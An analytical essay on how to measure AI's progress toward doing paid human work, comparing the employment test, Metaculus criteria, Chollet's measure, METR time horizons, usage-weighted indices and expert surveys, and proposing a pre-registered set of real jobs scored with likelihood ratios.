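Nilsson's *employment test*, proposed in 2005, measures AI progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wrote that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the slides of a lecture he gave in 2008, lists 22 examples, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counsellor. He took them from an American job-listing service with more than 1,500 job titles. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

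The test's strengths are that somebody else wrote the list, the tasks are whole jobs, and "acceptably" suggests an employer's standard. Counting the fraction of jobs AI can do is also much more informative than asking whether it can do all of them, since that answer will be no until it can do the last one. But at least nine of the 22 examples are manual, so a model that could do every office job would still fail about 40% of them. A simple count of job titles would also give geographers as much weight as retail salespeople.

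Nilsson later changed the test to ask whether people could automate a job, even if they hadn't, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear. This separates ability from slow adoption, but it means employers' decisions can no longer determine the result. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for American truck drivers. An exam is easier to run, but it usually states the problem in full, so it leaves out the part of the job that models do worst.

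The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a project that took a small step towards such exams. The project chose 13 tasks from six occupations and asked experts to rate how well AI and robots could do them. Many work tasks are unfamiliar to computer scientists, so their ratings are a poor substitute for testing the machines directly.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a checklist instead. Its question about the first general AI system, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote, requires one unified system to do four things. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* preserves an older wording:

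- pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to unmask it as a machine
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average 90% on a set of questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

By February 2026, the question no longer required 75% in each subject, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system could now make up for a bad failure in one subject with high marks in others, so the standard became easier to meet while people were still forecasting when AI would meet it.

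The Metaculus question is still open. In October 2025 the forecasters' median date was October 2033, and by mid-2026 Metaculus showed 8 November 2030. The forecast for a companion question about "weakly general" AI moved only from 15 August 2027 to 3 September 2027.

These dates are weak evidence about when AI will be able to do ordinary work. None of the four conditions is a paid job, and two are fixed sets of questions that developers can practise on. The system must meet all four, so the date depends on whichever is met last. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2028 could still answer 2031 because they expect the Ferrari condition to take that long.

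Checklists also tend to become less reliable signals over time. MIRI quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Metaculus guards against this by requiring a single system, which rules out a chess engine combined with a chatbot, but developers could still train that system for each condition separately.

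### Learning speed and task length

Chollet's measure deals with training directly by counting it against the system. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{practice}}$$

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill and both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 100 units of practice and the other 900. The totals are 200 and 1,000, so the first system scores five times as high. A Go engine that needed millions of games scores poorly however well it plays.

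These quantities are hard to measure because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would produce a given output, which nobody can calculate in general. Prior knowledge is especially hard to estimate for a language model, because its developers keep the training data secret. His ARC puzzles avoid the calculation by using tasks that need only the knowledge a young child has. But developers can still train models on similar puzzles, and the best scores on the latest set rose to almost 100% within months.

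A more practical version is to give a model an unfamiliar task and see whether it improves with practice. Epoch AI does this with a long, obscure board game. It wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could in principle learn. As of August 2026, models played it tolerably on the first try but improved little or not at all with repetition. The same test with an unfamiliar office procedure would bear directly on Patel's claim that learning on the job is the main obstacle.

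*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates METR's time horizons by timing people on a range of tasks, running models on the same tasks and finding the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Of the 170 tasks, 66 take a few seconds, most of another 97 take minutes, and seven are research problems that take hours. Because it looks for the halfway point, the method concentrates on the tasks that are most informative about each model.

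This works only if the set contains enough tasks of about the right length. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few of the tasks for METR to estimate its horizon precisely. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analysed them. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

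According to a note for METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but the model usually finishes such a task much faster.

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The essay also objects to "benchmark bias" in METR's tasks, which are all precisely specified and checkable by a computer. Developers can train models on tasks like these, so the scores may overstate what models can do on other kinds of tasks.

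METR's own data support the second objection. The researchers rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. That figure covers only models from early 2025 and before, so it can't be used to judge today's models.

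A reader of the essay replied that models had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that holds, forecasters can use the horizon to estimate how fast AI is improving, but they would need at least one result from real work to estimate what it can do in an office today. The objection about units is weaker, because a measure can predict well without describing difficulty correctly. Before METR's tasks became too easy, horizons closely tracked the Epoch Capabilities Index.

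### Weighting tasks by use

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks tests concentrate too much on hard problems. In Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, he proposes weighting tasks by how people use AI, much as a price index weights goods by what people buy. The weights could be the time people spend on each use or, better, what they would pay for it. In 2025 the basket included routine legal advice, homework, travel plans and recipe changes. Cowen suspected such an index would show much faster past progress than other tests, and much slower future progress, because many answers were already about as good as they could get.

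Weighting tasks by their share of AI use is a sensible way to measure how much AI helps its users, but it is a flawed measure of generality because people don't bring AI the jobs it can't do. In an invented example, a model's success rate rises from 90% to 95% at drafting letters and from 10% to 80% at routing circuit boards. If letters make up 95% of AI use and circuit boards the rest, the usage-weighted index rises from 86 to 94. If employers spend equal amounts on the two kinds of work, an index weighted by that spending rises from 50 to 87.5.

 

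A forecaster who cares about jobs should therefore weight tasks by what employers pay people to do them. Cowen's own view supports this, since he notes that baskets change over time and suggests also tracking progress on the uses people are likely to have in five years.

### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers along with earlier rounds. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether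 anyone would adopt it.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, and the gap was even larger in earlier surveys. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause.

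Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and self-contained, and thought that a job also includes finding out what needs doing. The earlier questions also differed, because people asked about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give later dates. Sceptics who open with an unrouted circuit board could have the same effect on their readers. The survey can't separate these explanations because it changed several things together.

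The estimates also depended on how people gave them. Those who gave the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance averaged 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is a very reliable forecast, and the respondents were experts in AI research rather than in forecasting or other people's jobs.

Definitions differ just as much in newer forecasts. The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) compares two of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong. A panel called LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. That is about twenty years later than the Metaculus date, even though Metaculus's definition requires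 a robot and LEAP's doesn't. The gap may arise because beating top experts at most tasks is much harder than passing the two exams Metaculus requires, but the two groups of forecasters may also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### Five familiar tasks compared

| Task | Picked by a rule? | Free of targeted training? | Whole job, incomplete brief? | Judged by a user? | Do systems differ? |
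|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a circuit board | No, sceptics chose it | Partly; engineers built a harness for it | No | No, software checks it | Yes, on large boards |
| Making a staff schedule | No, sceptics chose it | Unclear | On a real ward, yes; as a written puzzle, no | Rarely | Unknown on a real ward |
| Playing Go | No, researchers chose it | No | No | No, the rules decide | Little; the best programs beat everyone |
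| Solving open mathematical problems | Only from a list fixed beforehand | No | No | Partly; mathematicians decide what matters | Yes |
| Doing a sampled freelance project | Mostly | Unclear | Whole job, but a complete brief | Nearly; evaluators stand in for the client | Yes |

Go is the weakest signal of general ability among these tasks, which is consistent with how little AI's victories over Go champions predicted about its performance on other work. Mathematical problems are better signals if someone chooses the list in advance and reports every attempt. OpenAI's model produced papers on about 9% of the problems it tried. At a slope of 1, that success rate gives about 0.08 units of information per problem, a third of the maximum.

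Scheduling's value as a signal of general ability depends the most on which version of the task is tested. Sceptics chose a good example, because making a ward roster involves asking questions, weighing preferences and dealing with a manager who has to use the result. But most tests of models have used a written puzzle that leaves out all three. Circuit design has a similar problem, since routing begins after an engineer has placed the parts and entered the rules.

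### A set to fix in advance

A forecaster with a modest budget could run 40 jobs a year:

| Part | Jobs | How to draw them | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based occupations | 24 | Draw 12 occupations at random, weighted by total pay, and take the last job that each of two workers finished | The client or manager who asked for the work |
| Ward rosters | 6 | Draw six wards from a national list of hospitals | The ward manager |
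| Complete circuit boards | 6 | Take the first six large designs that an open-source site publishes after a set date | An engineer who has the board made and tests it |
| Unfamiliar procedures | 4 | Draw four from a sealed pool written for the test | An instructor who compares the tenth attempt with the first |

Only the 24 randomly drawn jobs should count towards an estimate of how general AI is. The rosters and boards were included because sceptics named them, and the procedures test learning, so each needs a separate score.

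The forecaster would publish these rules before the draw:

1. Name the models, the date and one standard harness with ordinary office software. Nobody may build a harness for a particular job.
2. Give the agent the brief and files that the worker originally had, and let it message the client, who answers questions but volunteers nothing.
3. Have a second professional do each job under the same conditions, and drop any job that this person can't do either. Judges don't learn which work came from AI.
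4. Let judges use the work for two weeks before they decide whether they would pay for it.
5. Retire a job when models from three developers have passed it two years running, or when its details leak. Replace it with the next job in the original random order, never with one chosen for being hard.
6. Keep counting retired jobs as passes, unless they leaked. Otherwise the score would stay low however much AI improved.

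A set of 24 jobs can detect only large changes. If a model passes half of them, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, and somewhat more if the model tends to pass or fail jobs in the same occupation together.

It can still move a forecast if people write down their expectations first. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to pass each job with probability 2/3 if AI will do most remote work within two years, and 5/12 if it won't. For $k$ passes out of 24, the likelihood ratio is

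$$\left(\frac{2/3}{5/12}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1/3}{7/12}\right)^{24-k} = 1.6^{\,k} \times 0.571^{\,24-k}$$

Sixteen passes would favour the two-year hypothesis by about 21 to 1, and ten would count against it by about 23 to 1. Thirteen passes would barely change the forecast. These ratios hold only if the results are independent, so failures with a common cause should count for less.
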